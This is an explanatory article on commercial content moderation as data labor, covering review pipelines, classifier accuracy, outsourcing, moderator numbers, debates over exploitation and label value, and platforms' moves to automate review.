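# Content moderation as data labor that trains computing systems

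## What content moderators do and who employs them

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post online against a set of rules, then removing, restricting or leaving up each item. Some of the rules come from law and the rest from the company that runs the site. Software does much of the checking. Content moderators are people who do part of the rest. They look at posts, images, videos and, more recently, text written by chatbots, and decide whether each item breaks a rule.

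That decision settles what happens to the post, and the company can also store it and use it to train software to make the same decision next time. People therefore disagree about what sort of work moderation is. Some call it data labor, meaning human activity that produces the data from which a company's computing systems learn, and conclude that moderators are building something valuable for the platforms. Others see it as a paid safety service, so grim that machines should take it over wherever they can. Still others think both descriptions overlook the main part of the work, which is judgment. Much of this disagreement depends on details of the job.

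### One video, from upload to appeal

TikTok puts every uploaded video through automated moderation before any person reviews it. In 2021, according to TikTok (2021), the software flagged possible violations and a member of the safety team confirmed or cleared them. People now review a much smaller share of flagged videos. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

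Moderators review content that the software misses or cannot decide on. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton (2026) in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that moderators see material including pornography, terrorist content, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse.

If the software passes the fight clip and a viewer reports it, the clip joins a review queue, the ordered list of items waiting for a human decision. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, software routes each item to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge and then ranks it, according to the company's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta explains elsewhere that the ranking depends on how much harm the item could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. So a clip that may show a killing, and that thousands of people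 are sharing, should go ahead of a rude comment with six views. The comment may never reach a reviewer. When Facebook moved to using automation first for all types of violation, its *How We Review Content* (2020) said that reviewers would be less likely to look at minor reports about posts that few people were seeing.

The moderator opens the clip in a review tool. Meta says its tool has a standard layout for each type of content, a search function for the rules and a highlighter for regional slurs. The moderator then decides whether the clip breaks a rule, which rule, and what to do about it. These decisions require judgment. A street fight might count as graphic violence, as news, or as bullying if the person on the ground is a classmate of whoever posted it. Meta's *How review teams work* uses bullying as an example of a case that needs context, because it depends so much on how the people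 involved know each other. A moderator who cannot tell can pass the clip up to specialists. Otherwise the options include deleting it, warning the user or banning the account. TikTok can also leave a video up but keep it out of its recommended feed.

The time moderators spend on each decision varies widely. A typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each, according to Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, a study built on workshops with 33 people in the field. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 in-house staff in 2020 at a mid-sized chat platform they call FanBase. The workload was lighter there, with established moderators handling 500 reports a week. One of them said that gore took about two seconds. For a spam report, a moderator had to open the report, look at the link,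 check the message's background data, run the link through a virus checker, then delete it and ban the sender if it proved malicious. Deleting a very large chat room required a second opinion. The team once argued for an hour or two about false claims of election fraud, reached no real conclusion and ended up warning a few users, though the database record of such a decision can look much the same as that of one made in two seconds.

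If the moderator removes the fight clip, TikTok tells the uploader why and offers an appeal. In the EU, software may not decide that appeal alone. *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, a written question from the European Parliament to the European Commission, quotes the requirement that qualified staff supervise such decisions. TikTok says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last three months of 2025. This figure doesn't measure how many removals were mistakes, because a wrongly removed video usually stays down if its owner doesn't appeal.

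### Labels, classifiers and two ways to be wrong

A label is a recorded human judgment about an item, such as "graphic violence" or "allowed". A classifier is a model that scores how likely a new item is to break a rule. Engineers train it by showing it many labeled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels as often as possible. Meta (2022) explains that a new classifier starts with low confidence, so people make the final decisions, and that the classifier learns from each decision and grows more accurate after thousands of them. A separate system acts on the classifier's prediction by deleting the post, showing it to fewer people or sending it to a reviewer.

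A language model is more general. It is trained on large amounts of text, and a company can give it a written rule to apply to posts, so it may need few or no labeled examples for a new rule. Somebody still has to check whether the model applies the rule properly. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares the decisions of its newer AI systems with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the systems act. The reviewers' decisions serve as reference labels, the answers that count as correct.

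Any moderator, human or machine, can remove something the rules allow (a false removal) or leave up something they forbid (a missed violation). Meta gives the example of an image containing health misinformation. One person posts a screenshot of it with a menu bar at the top, and another posts a version in which two small word changes make the headline true. Software that is too aggressive removes the true version, and software that is too cautious fails to recognize the screenshot. Making a given system stricter usually reduces missed violations but increases false removals.

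The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96, which means that 96 of every 100 items its systems marked as violations really were violations. Its recall was 0.52, which means that the systems caught about half of all violations. Facebook also reported that 1.00 of all its decisions were right, a measure called accuracy. Accuracy can be this high despite the low recall because so few posts break any rule. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, so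 software that approved everything would probably also have very high accuracy. YouTube reported a recall of only 0.0015 for users' videos, so it and Facebook are probably measuring different things, and their figures may not be comparable.

### Three jobs that share a name

People use "moderation" for at least three jobs, and arguments about data labor go wrong quickly when the jobs run together.

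The fight clip went through live review, in which a moderator decides what happens to a real post and somebody will notice the outcome. The label is a by-product of that decision, if the company keeps it. Meta's account of training shows that it uses its reviewers' decisions, and TikTok (2021) wrote that feedback from moderators improves its machine learning and helps it detect new trends.

Other workers label material only so that engineers can build a model. They may review the same sort of clip as moderators do, but their labels don't affect the person who posted it. Blackwell describes them as a separate workforce, as invisible as the moderators, that companies can hire on demand through online marketplaces such as MTurk.

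Workers also label data to make chatbots safer. They read hateful, sexual or violent passages, look at similar images, or grade a chatbot's answers, and mark what is wrong with each. Developers use these labels to train a filter or to train the chatbot itself not to produce such material, so the label is the product in this job too. The work is part of a much wider trade in data for AI, and a good deal of that data is harmless to look at. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports on underpaid Kenyans in that trade, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America) reports on Americans in it, who lack mental health protections.

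One way to tell the jobs apart is by whether the work would still be useful if nobody stored the decisions. The live moderator would still have taken down the clip, but the other workers' day of work would have served no purpose.

In practice, moderation and data labeling overlap. Outsourcing firms sell both, as Blackwell notes, so one employer may well employ people for both. Some moderators reject the distinction. *Unveiling* (2026), a Data Workers' Inquiry account of TikTok's London workforce, counts content moderators as one group of "data workers". Automation also shifts human work toward labeling. Meta says people will write the rules, train and test the AI systems, and keep the hardest decisions. If it holds to that plan, a growing part of the human work left at Meta will be deliberately producing labels.

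### From platform to outsourcing firm to worker

Commercial moderators are paid, while volunteer moderators are unpaid users who run an online community and enforce its rules. Many services depend on both. FanBase, for example, had around forty people on its safety team and some 10 million monthly active users, which was only feasible because members of its chat rooms also policed the rooms by their own standards.

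Some commercial moderators work directly for the platform, but many more work for outsourcing firms, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ 2025). Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs are among the larger ones. The platform writes the rules, and the outsourcing firm hires people to apply them, often far from where the rules were written. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn) names Kenya and the Philippines as common destinations and notes that the guidelines and algorithms come largely from richer countries. Meta, for instance, contracted Sama to moderate content from Nairobi (Zeale).

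UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which draws on more than forty workers in six countries, argues that the industry is structured this way to distance the big technology companies from responsibility. UNI is a union federation with an interest in the matter, and cheaper labor would also explain the arrangement. Whatever the motive, a moderator with a grievance about the pace of work or the rules has an employer who only partly controls either.

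### How many moderators there are

There is no reliable count of content moderators. Just Tech's notice of *Behind the Screen*, a book by Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA, gives a figure of more than 100,000 commercial moderators. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, in an estimate cited by Blackwell, also gives a figure of over 100,000, but this includes everyone in the field, such as engineers and policy staff. The two figures cannot both be roughly right unless nearly everyone in the field is a moderator. That is not the case at Meta, which has reported 40,000 people in "safety and security" and over 15,000 reviewers.

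Company totals are unclear in other ways. TikTok claimed more than 40,000 safety professionals worldwide in its *Terms of Service Report* for the end of 2023, a filing with the state of California. Its report for the second half of 2025 gives the number as "thousands".

Euronews reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, with six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. By the first half of 2026 the total was 3,738, a drop of about 41%. Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between March and August 2026, according to Drecksler (2026). EU law sets no minimum number of moderators, and Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Digital Services Act has no specific rules on moderation resources.

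Adding such figures together would be a mistake, for reasons Trujillo and colleagues give. The language breakdowns can count one moderator several times. Facebook and Instagram share staff, some of whom also handle posts from outside the EU. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators, and YouTube reported 6,024 with no languages and no explanation. The trend within one company is better evidence than any total. Moderator numbers are falling at both TikTok and Meta, and Meta intends to cut many more. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. Worldwide, tens of thousands of commercial moderators is a safe estimate, and somewhat over 100,000 at the peak is plausible.

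### How the work became public

Outsiders were slow to learn about this work, partly because moderators sign non-disclosure agreements. Academic research on moderation mostly dealt with users and policy. Roberts studied the workers instead, coined the term "commercial content moderation" for their work, and brought the research together in *Behind the Screen* (2019), the founding study of the subject.

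The press was reporting on content moderators before the book came out. In March 2018 Fortune (2018) covered YouTube's decision to limit moderators to four hours of video a day to protect their mental health. It predicted that software would probably win out over people, much as Google's algorithms had beaten Yahoo's hand-sorted web directory. Two years later Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit involving more than 11,000 moderators, many with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Secrecy has continued despite the publicity, and moderators in Ghana who worked on Meta's platforms told TBIJ (2025) that they were not allowed to tell even their families what they did or who they did it for.

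## The view that moderation is data labor and builds company assets

The case for calling moderation data labor grew out of an argument about ordinary internet users. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) contrasted two attitudes to the data people generate online. One treats data as capital, a by-product of people using free services, so the company that collects it owns it and keeps the returns. The other treats it as labor, so it belongs to the people who produce it, and paying them would encourage more and better data. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues wanted companies and governments to move toward treating data as labor. They thought this would also change what people expect from AI: instead of preparing for mass unemployment with a universal basic income, societies could create "data jobs" in which people took pride.

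Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argued that almost nobody gets paid for their data because of habit and market power. Users had grown used to free services before their data became so valuable, and a few large companies now dominate the market for it. Such a buyer, called a monopsonist, can hold pay down because sellers have few alternatives. Some evidence came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where researchers varied pay at random and found that a 10% cut would lose the buyer well under 10% of the labor. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues inferred that Facebook and Google have far more of this power, since they face less competition than someone posting small tasks on MTurk.

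They also conceded that the data is partly the firms' own creation, because firms have to track, record and organize what users do. They acknowledged that nobody had measured what share of the digital economy's value the data accounts for, and said only that they doubted it was negligible. Two of the five worked at Microsoft, which they said might benefit if users saw themselves as producers.

None of this was about moderators, and the complaint about "free" data does not apply to paid workers. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". An activity qualifies if it creates or improves data and the data helps somebody make money, whether or not the person doing it is paid or realizes it is happening. This is broader than producing training data, since a record can make money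 without being used to train a model.

Li and colleagues classify content moderation as data labor in a single sentence, alongside crowdsourcing and Wikipedia-style collaboration, on the grounds that it improves computing systems and so benefits technology companies financially. The study they cite for this is about the emotional labor of volunteer moderators on Reddit, so it provides little evidence that moderation improves computing systems. Li and colleagues also exclude most data cleaning and filtering from data labor, and one could object that filtering is what moderators do. The best answer is probably that a moderator's decision is a record that did not exist when the user posted the content.

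The meaning of "data labor" still varies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard for developers of large AI models, uses it for the work of people who collect, annotate, clean or validate a developer's data. A developer earns a point for naming the organization that employs these workers, even if it discloses nothing else about their employment.

### The argument in five steps

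Applied to moderators, the view amounts to this argument:

1. Companies record moderators' decisions as labels.
2. The labels improve systems that the companies own.
3. Those systems earn or save money.
4. Companies pay moderators at most for the hour of review and give them no say over later uses of the labels.
5. Therefore, moderators add to an asset in which they have no share.

Meta's own description of how its classifiers learn supports the first two premises. SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop* also describes how moderators' decisions become training data. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the third premise, holding that moderators' decisions train detection systems, and that these systems both let platforms grow and support the recommendation algorithms that bring in advertising revenue. Five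 of its eight authors are officers of the African Content Moderators Union, so this is close to the argument moderators themselves make. Neither account traces a specific label into a specific model.

The third premise is the hardest to check. Li and colleagues list revenue among the things outsiders can barely study, because it depends on what companies do with data privately. But researchers have estimated the monetary value of the work done by Reddit's volunteers. An employer can reply to the fourth premise that the wage already pays for the decision and any later use of it.

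Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not show that anyone has done wrong. A carpenter who builds shelves for a shop adds to an asset without owning any of it, and few people think the shop owes the carpenter a cut of its sales. The conclusion supports a complaint only with a further premise, and people who hold this view disagree about what that premise is. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues would say that the buyer has too much market power for the price to be fair. Critics of exploitation would say that poverty left the worker with little choice. The union complains that employers treat skilled work as unskilled.

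### Six dimensions, applied to three people

Li and colleagues proposed six dimensions to explain why some people who produce data can bargain over it while others can't. Each dimension is a scale on which any kind of data labor can be placed. They say little about where moderators belong, except to cite Reddit's volunteers as people who know that a company captures their work. The table applies their definitions to a commercial moderator, a volunteer moderator and a user who reports a post.

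| Dimension | Commercial moderator | Volunteer moderator | User who reports a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility: does the person know that a company captures the work? | Yes | Mostly | Yes, as far as the report itself goes |
| End-use awareness: does the person know how the data makes money? | Often not | Partly | Rarely |
| Collaboration: does the work involve other people? | Somewhat | A great deal | No |
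| Openness: can outsiders use the resulting data? | No | Partly, if the community is public | No |
| Replaceability: could many others do it? | Yes in English, less so in rarer languages | Less easily, since it takes knowledge of the community | Usually |
| Livelihood overlap: is it part of the person's job? | Yes | No | No |

SHARE Foundation regards reporting a post as unpaid labor too, since reports help the platform find material for its training data. This is a marginal case, because users report posts to get somebody to look at them and their contribution is small. A report only brings the post into the review queue, where a moderator supplies the label.

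Commercial moderators know they are making decisions, but they may not know how else the company uses those decisions. According to Pidoux and colleagues, some have contracts that call them customer service representatives, although they moderate content and label data as well. Knowing how a company uses their work could change how people do it. Li and colleagues cite contributors to Wikidata, a free public database, who said they would lose motivation if companies used it mainly for profit.

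Volunteers' data is hard to withdraw because it is public. Researchers have used a public collection of Reddit posts to build automated moderation tools and language models, and nobody can take back copies already in circulation. A commercial moderator's labels stay inside the company, which should make them easier to withdraw. But existing deletion laws cover personal data, and Li and colleagues think lawmakers would have to extend them to data such as image labels. The laws probably don't cover a moderator's decision about a stranger's video either.

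In discussing replaceability, Li and colleagues point to translators, who can charge more if they know a rare language. By that logic, TikTok's six Estonian-language moderators should have been in a strong bargaining position in 2024. But the company had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish, which suggests that a platform can also respond to a scarce skill by doing without it.

Employment law may give people some control over data they produce at work, but Li and colleagues point out that this does not help people the technology company doesn't employ. Outsourced moderators are in this position because their employment contracts are with another company.

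Li and colleagues also note that shelf life, meaning how long data stays useful, matters to the company. Their example of data that goes out of date is data for detecting misinformation, which requires new examples constantly. A label for nudity presumably stays useful longer than one for this week's election rumor. The shorter the shelf life, the more often the company has to return to the people who produce the labels.

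### What moderators can do with their leverage

Data leverage is the influence that people have over a technology company because its systems depend on their data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to use it. People can withhold or delete their data, which is called a data strike. They can poison the data by supplying misleading examples. They can also give their data to a competitor, which the paper calls conscious data contribution.

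A small data strike does hardly any damage to a large company. Models improve quickly with their first examples and slowly after that, so losing a few examples out of millions reduces accuracy only slightly. Helping a competitor that has little data is effective for the same reason. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 20% of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80% of the best possible performance. Poisoning may require even less data, under 1% of the training set in some experiments. But companies look for poisoned data, and if they find and delete it, the poisoning has only the effect of a strike.

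Commercial moderators can use almost none of these tactics. They can't delete labels they don't own, and their non-disclosure agreements presumably bar them from giving the labels to a rival. They could poison the data by making wrong decisions on purpose, but that would mean leaving a beheading video up or deleting an innocent person's post. Vincent and colleagues warn of the harm in poisoning systems that block hate speech. Moderators can still hold an ordinary strike, which makes the review queue grow the same day, whatever happens to the models later.

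Volunteers are better placed, and Reddit's moderators have shut down their communities in protest. Vincent and colleagues count this as a data strike, while Li and colleagues cite Reddit moderators' collective bargaining for better tools as early evidence that data laborers can exert power. But the protest is weak evidence that moderators' data gives them power, because it also closed parts of the site to readers, which Reddit would have minded even if no model had ever been trained on the moderators' work.

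### Exploitation and colonial extraction

Some critics described online activity as labor well before the debate about data. *Free Labor* (Terranova, 2003), an essay first published in 2000, discusses the volunteers who hosted chat rooms for the internet company America Online (AOL). In 1996 AOL had over thirty thousand volunteers, and according to a magazine report that Terranova cites, they helped it bring in at least $7 million a month, or roughly $230 per volunteer. In early 1999, when AOL had fifteen thousand volunteers, seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages.

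Terranova describes such work as simultaneously "voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited", so people can be exploited even in work they enjoy. Terranova does not consider all unpaid work exploited, however, because the people who built the early online communities gave their time willingly and got conversation and company in return. Labor is also a wider category than employment, so someone can be working without a contract. These points apply readily to volunteer moderators. But the essay is a theory of unpaid online work and covers training data only by extension. AOL made its money from people spending time online, and the argument does not depend on any software learning from the hosts.

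It fits commercial moderators less well, because they are paid and few of them can enjoy the videos. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied a closer case, paid data workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at Alamo, an outsourcing firm in Argentina whose tasks include content moderation. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of ideas, practices and objects that keeps a power relationship in place. To describe the one in data production, they examined 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight machine learning practitioners who commission such work.

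Alamo recruits young people from poor neighborhoods in and around Buenos Aires as part of its mission. One of its managers explained that the firm prefers not to hire candidates who seem able to find work elsewhere. Miceli and Posada argue that this dependence produces obedience, because people who need the work follow instructions that they think are wrong. One Venezuelan worker recalled from the training that, to succeed, you had to think like a machine and not like a human. The tools also limit workers to choosing labels from a fixed menu, and workers helped design the categories only once in all the projects that the researchers observed at Alamo.

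The same interviews contain the main evidence on the other side. The Alamo workers were satisfied because the firm treated them better than previous employers had. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. This is compatible with Miceli and Posada's argument that the firms profit from how bad the alternatives are, since a person can gain from a bargain that also exploits them. But shutting the platforms down with nothing better to replace them would make the workers poorer.

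Miceli and Posada argue mainly from poverty and dependence. Pidoux and colleagues make the colonial version of the charge more clearly. They mapped 17 firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and concluded that the firms mainly serve clients in North America and Europe. They note that outsourcing often follows colonial ties, as between France and Madagascar. They also adopt the phrase "digital apartheid" for a system in which Africans clean up the internet for users elsewhere, while platforms devote little or no moderation to incitement and hate speech in African countries. If that is right, African countries supply labor and labels but get little of the profit or protection, and higher wages would solve only part of the problem.

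The map is weaker evidence than it looks. Pidoux and colleagues had client information for only seven of the firms, and six of the 17 are headquartered in Africa. They also list one firm as having more than three million employees, which can't be right.

### The demand for professional recognition

Officers of the African Content Moderators Union and their academic co-authors object to writers who call data workers invisible or an underclass, because this can undermine people who are trying to gain respect as professionals. Union members oppose their working conditions and employers who treat the work as something anyone could do, but not moderation itself. Pidoux and colleagues take their framework from Axel Honneth, who holds that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on how much others esteem their work.

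In this version, the labels matter mainly as proof of what moderators contribute. If their decisions train AI systems, moderators are AI workers and should have that status. Pidoux and colleagues go further and argue that moderators' work for social media now contributes to language models, because companies train these models on social media posts. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that moderators affect which posts remain available as training data, but it doesn't show that developers have used the moderators' labels.

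Pidoux and colleagues want employers to recognize skills that include adaptability, availability and mental resilience. But they treat working beyond one's contracted hours as overwork in one place and as a sign of an unrecognized skill in another. And if resilience is a qualification for watching violent videos, an employer could advertise for it instead of reducing the number of videos.

They also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them moderators. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 43 complained of limited career prospects. The union circulated the questionnaire, and 83% of the respondents were unemployed at the time, so the survey is better evidence of what the union's supporters want than of what moderators want in general.

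### What each version would change

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues want to create a working market for data through competition between buyers, a data labor union that could call strikes, and laws that give people control over their data. They were also trying to calculate payments by estimating how much each piece of data improves a model. Li and colleagues are more skeptical about prices because the value of a single data point is largely guesswork. They suggest that people could ask for a say in how companies automate. Moderators whose jobs are at risk might well prefer having that say to being paid a fraction of a cent per label.

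Miceli and Posada care less about the price of a label than about workers' dependence on the clients who buy it. They want companies to explain what the data is for, offer better working conditions and let workers question their instructions. Surprisingly for a critique of exploitation, much of their argument appeals to clients' self-interest, since they argue that workers who are treated well produce better data. AlgorithmWatch's *Moderators* (2023), subtitled "Exploited to Train AI", calls for fair working conditions along the whole value chain, which would improve the jobs but leave ownership of the labels unchanged. The union wants moderation to be recognized as a skilled occupation, with pay and protection to match. It also needs legal registration, which it has so far been unable to get.

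These remedies can conflict. Paying by the label rewards speed and volume, which does little for a union that wants employers to value expertise. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues regard more data work as progress, whereas Miceli and Posada say data work can't be dignified unless it offers people a sustainable future.

The versions also differ in how much they depend on labels being valuable. If language models come to need very few new labels, the market price of a moderator's label will fall toward zero. Those who want a market in data could then ask for little more than back pay for labels that companies have already used, an idea that Li and colleagues raise for data laborers generally. The drop in price would not affect the charge of exploitation, because a worker with no other options is just as dependent when the labels are worthless. The union could no longer claim that its members are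 essential to AI, but it could still say that judging a video of a street fight in Addis Ababa takes skill.

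## The view that moderation is a paid service and automation a relief

Platforms rarely discuss who should profit from moderators' labels, so their answer to the data labor argument has to be inferred from how they buy moderation and how they defend automating it. On this view, a platform pays people to keep its service usable and owes them nothing more. If software can screen videos of beheadings in their place, that is a benefit, above all to the moderators. One can accept either the claim about pay or the claim about welfare while rejecting the other.

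### Moderation as an operating cost

Alistair Law, a public policy director at TikTok, told MPs on Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a safe environment is "a commercial imperative" because TikTok depends on advertising and advertisers want to appear somewhere safe (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act also require some moderation. Moderation then looks rather like cleaning in a shopping mall, which people don't visit for the clean floors but would avoid if the floors were filthy.

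TikTok (2026) told the same committee that it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025. Law put uploads at 100 million videos a day, which works out at about five cents a video, though the money presumably also pays for engineers, policy staff and software. A company that pays outsourcing firms for moderation will naturally see a cheaper way of getting it as good management. The former finance chief of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, told investors that using more AI and less manual moderation had freed up cash, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025).

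Even if all of this is true, moderators may also be building an asset. Drug companies record most of their research spending as an expense, yet the research still produces patents. The platforms' case therefore depends on whether moderators' wages pay for that asset as well as for the moderation.

### What the wage buys

A toolmaker who builds a machine for a factory is much like the carpenter who built the shop's shelves. The machine may run for twenty years, but the toolmaker is paid only for building it. Employers usually own what employees make on the job, whether it is a machine, a manual or computer code. Employers also take the risk, since the toolmaker keeps the wage if the machine breaks in its first week, and a moderator keeps the wage if the company never trains a model on the labels or trains one that doesn't work. The moderator's claim looks even weaker than the toolmaker's in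 one respect, because the platform already has what it paid for once the fight clip comes down, and storing the decision takes no extra effort from the moderator.

Some moderators do put in extra effort, however. The Star's article, which comes from Bloomberg, draws on interviews with 13 moderators. One of them, given the pseudonym Kevin, screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa for an outsourcing firm. For a video of a fight, he had to record whether a hand went up, whether it came down at a particular speed, whether it hit anyone and whether there was blood. Much of this detail seems unnecessary for deciding whether the video should stay up. He also corrects the software's suggestions, which he estimates are wrong up to 70% of the time. Kevin is therefore helping to build the software as well as moderating videos.

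Kevin believes that his corrections will train his replacement, but his bosses haven't told him so. He infers this partly because his coworkers often have to review the same clip. Workers who have to guess what their labels are for can't bargain over that use, as a toolmaker could by asking for more money to build a machine that will make toolmakers unnecessary. Disclosure might not have raised his pay, though, because a worker also needs other job options to bargain. Peter, another Nigerian moderator in The Star, guessed that he would soon be unnecessary, and nothing in his account suggests that this got him a better deal. Still, telling people what their labels are for costs a company very little and lets them decide whether to take part.

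The toolmaker comparison fits people hired to label data much better, since they presumably know what the labels are for. Law told MPs that TikTok's recent job cuts included some of these workers because technical development had superseded their task.

Weak bargaining power is a broader problem for the wage argument. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a talk in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), he called the work notably poorly paid and said that people with better options leave. At Airbnb's outsourced safety teams, workers stayed about nine months on average. Those who remain tend to have the fewest alternatives, so they are poorly placed to negotiate, though a platform could take the turnover as evidence that nobody is trapped.

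Still, the same is true of many cleaners and warehouse workers, whose work may not train any system. If the problem is that the wage is too low, a higher wage would fix it, and moderators wouldn't need a share in the model. The platforms have the stronger argument here, though outsourcing complicates it. A platform might pay the outsourcing firm extra for training data without the moderator receiving any of that money, so even a fair price for the labels wouldn't guarantee a fair wage. A wage also doesn't always cover all later use. Film actors receive further payments when a studio reuses their work, because their unions negotiated those payments.

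The wage argument covers commercial moderators at most, because volunteers are unpaid. A platform could reply that volunteers accepted its terms of service, or that they get to run a community the way they like. Those may be good replies, but they concern consent and what volunteers get out of the work, so they need a separate defense.

### One label among millions

A platform can also say that a label is worth almost nothing until engineers combine it with millions of others. The obvious test is to train a model with and without the label and compare the two versions. For nearly every label, the difference will be close to zero. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), a study of proposals to share AI profits with the people who supply data, points out that retraining for every item would take too much computing, so it used a statistical shortcut to estimate the differences.

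This test can be misleading when labels overlap. Suppose two moderators label the same clip, and the model needs only one of the labels to improve by one point. Removing either label changes nothing, so each appears to be worth zero. Removing both costs the full point. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a label adds over every order in which the labels could have arrived:

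value of label *i* = average over all orders of [V(earlier labels plus *i*) − V(earlier labels)]

Here V is the model's performance when it learns from a given set of labels. In the example, each label adds one point in the half of the orders where it comes first and nothing in the half where it comes second, so each is worth half a point and together they account for the whole gain. *Data Shapley* (2019), which applies the idea to machine learning, stresses that a label's value also depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. A company therefore could not write a fixed value for a label into a contract.

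The platforms are right that a single label will still usually be worth very little, but each moderator supplies many. Willner spoke of moderators making a thousand decisions a day, or roughly 200,000 in a working year. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per label, a year's labels would be worth $200. At one cent, they would be worth $2,000, a serious sum for a moderator in Nairobi. Platforms already pay for individual reviews, though each is also worth only cents.

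Engineers and moderators can both truthfully say that the older classifiers would not have existed without them, but that doesn't settle how to divide the proceeds. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) offers methods for splitting a payment among the people who contributed data, but someone must first decide how much of the profit came from data. Willner's description of older classifiers as a mathematical simulation of what a person would have decided supports the moderators' claim. Language models need far fewer labels from the platform's own moderators, which strengthens the engineers' claim.

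### Meta's reasons for automating

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Meta (2026) said the main reason was better enforcement, since in early tests the systems had caught more violations than its review teams and made fewer mistakes. It also expected the systems to respond faster to events. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta can also add capacity in any of these languages when needed, which is a real advantage over hiring because an outsourcing firm can't find a hundred Estonian speakers on the night of a riot.

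Meta described some work as "better-suited to technology", such as repetitive review of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, including drug sales and scams. Moderators who spoke to Bloomberg would dispute the second example, since they said that child predators study automated systems and learn faster than the software. Meta plans to keep people in charge of some decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

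Meta did not say how much it would save, how many people would lose work or whether moderators would be better off. Its remark about graphic content came closest to a welfare argument, but it was about which tasks suit software. The Financial Times did report a financial motive. Its sources said the switch could save Meta billions of dollars a year and was part of a wider plan to cut operating costs, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

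The stated reasons may still be true, because software can be both cheaper and more accurate. But a company that wants to save money has reason to start by automating whatever is most expensive to review, which may not be what is most harmful to look at.

### The case for sparing moderators

Others have made the welfare argument openly. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) stated that automating moderation benefits "the wellbeing of those involved", and Law told MPs that TikTok has a duty of care to its moderators. People outside the large companies agree, at least about the worst material. Vaishnavi, an expert, told CJR that when software removes child sexual abuse material automatically, "humans don't have to be subjected" to it.

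The argument starts from the fact that watching violence and abuse all day injures some moderators, sometimes for long after they leave the job. Software can sort the same material without hurting anyone. So wherever software decides about as well as a person would, a company that keeps using people is hurting them just to give them an income, and there are safer ways to do that. Few people would call it a mistake for a city to buy pumps to replace the workers who clear its sewers by hand, even though those workers would lose their jobs.

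Besides the trauma, Willner describes boredom and moral strain. Much of what moderators see breaks no rule, and Willner compares the work to staring at static on a television and waiting for something meaningful to appear. Moderators also have to apply somebody else's morality to things they feel strongly about.

The scale of uploads strengthens the argument. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of TikTok's 100 million daily uploads, the company would need more than 100,000 people working eight hours every day, which is about the highest plausible estimate of the number of commercial moderators worldwide. Without automation, a platform would have to expose far more people to harmful material or leave most videos unchecked. Tarleton Gillespie, in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), is wary of this reasoning and doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if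 they could do it effectively.

Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur's complaint that critics disapprove when moderation traumatizes people, then object to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI takes over. Heer replies that Meta chose to grow so large. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help decide whether people or AI should review current uploads.

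### Who gets the relief

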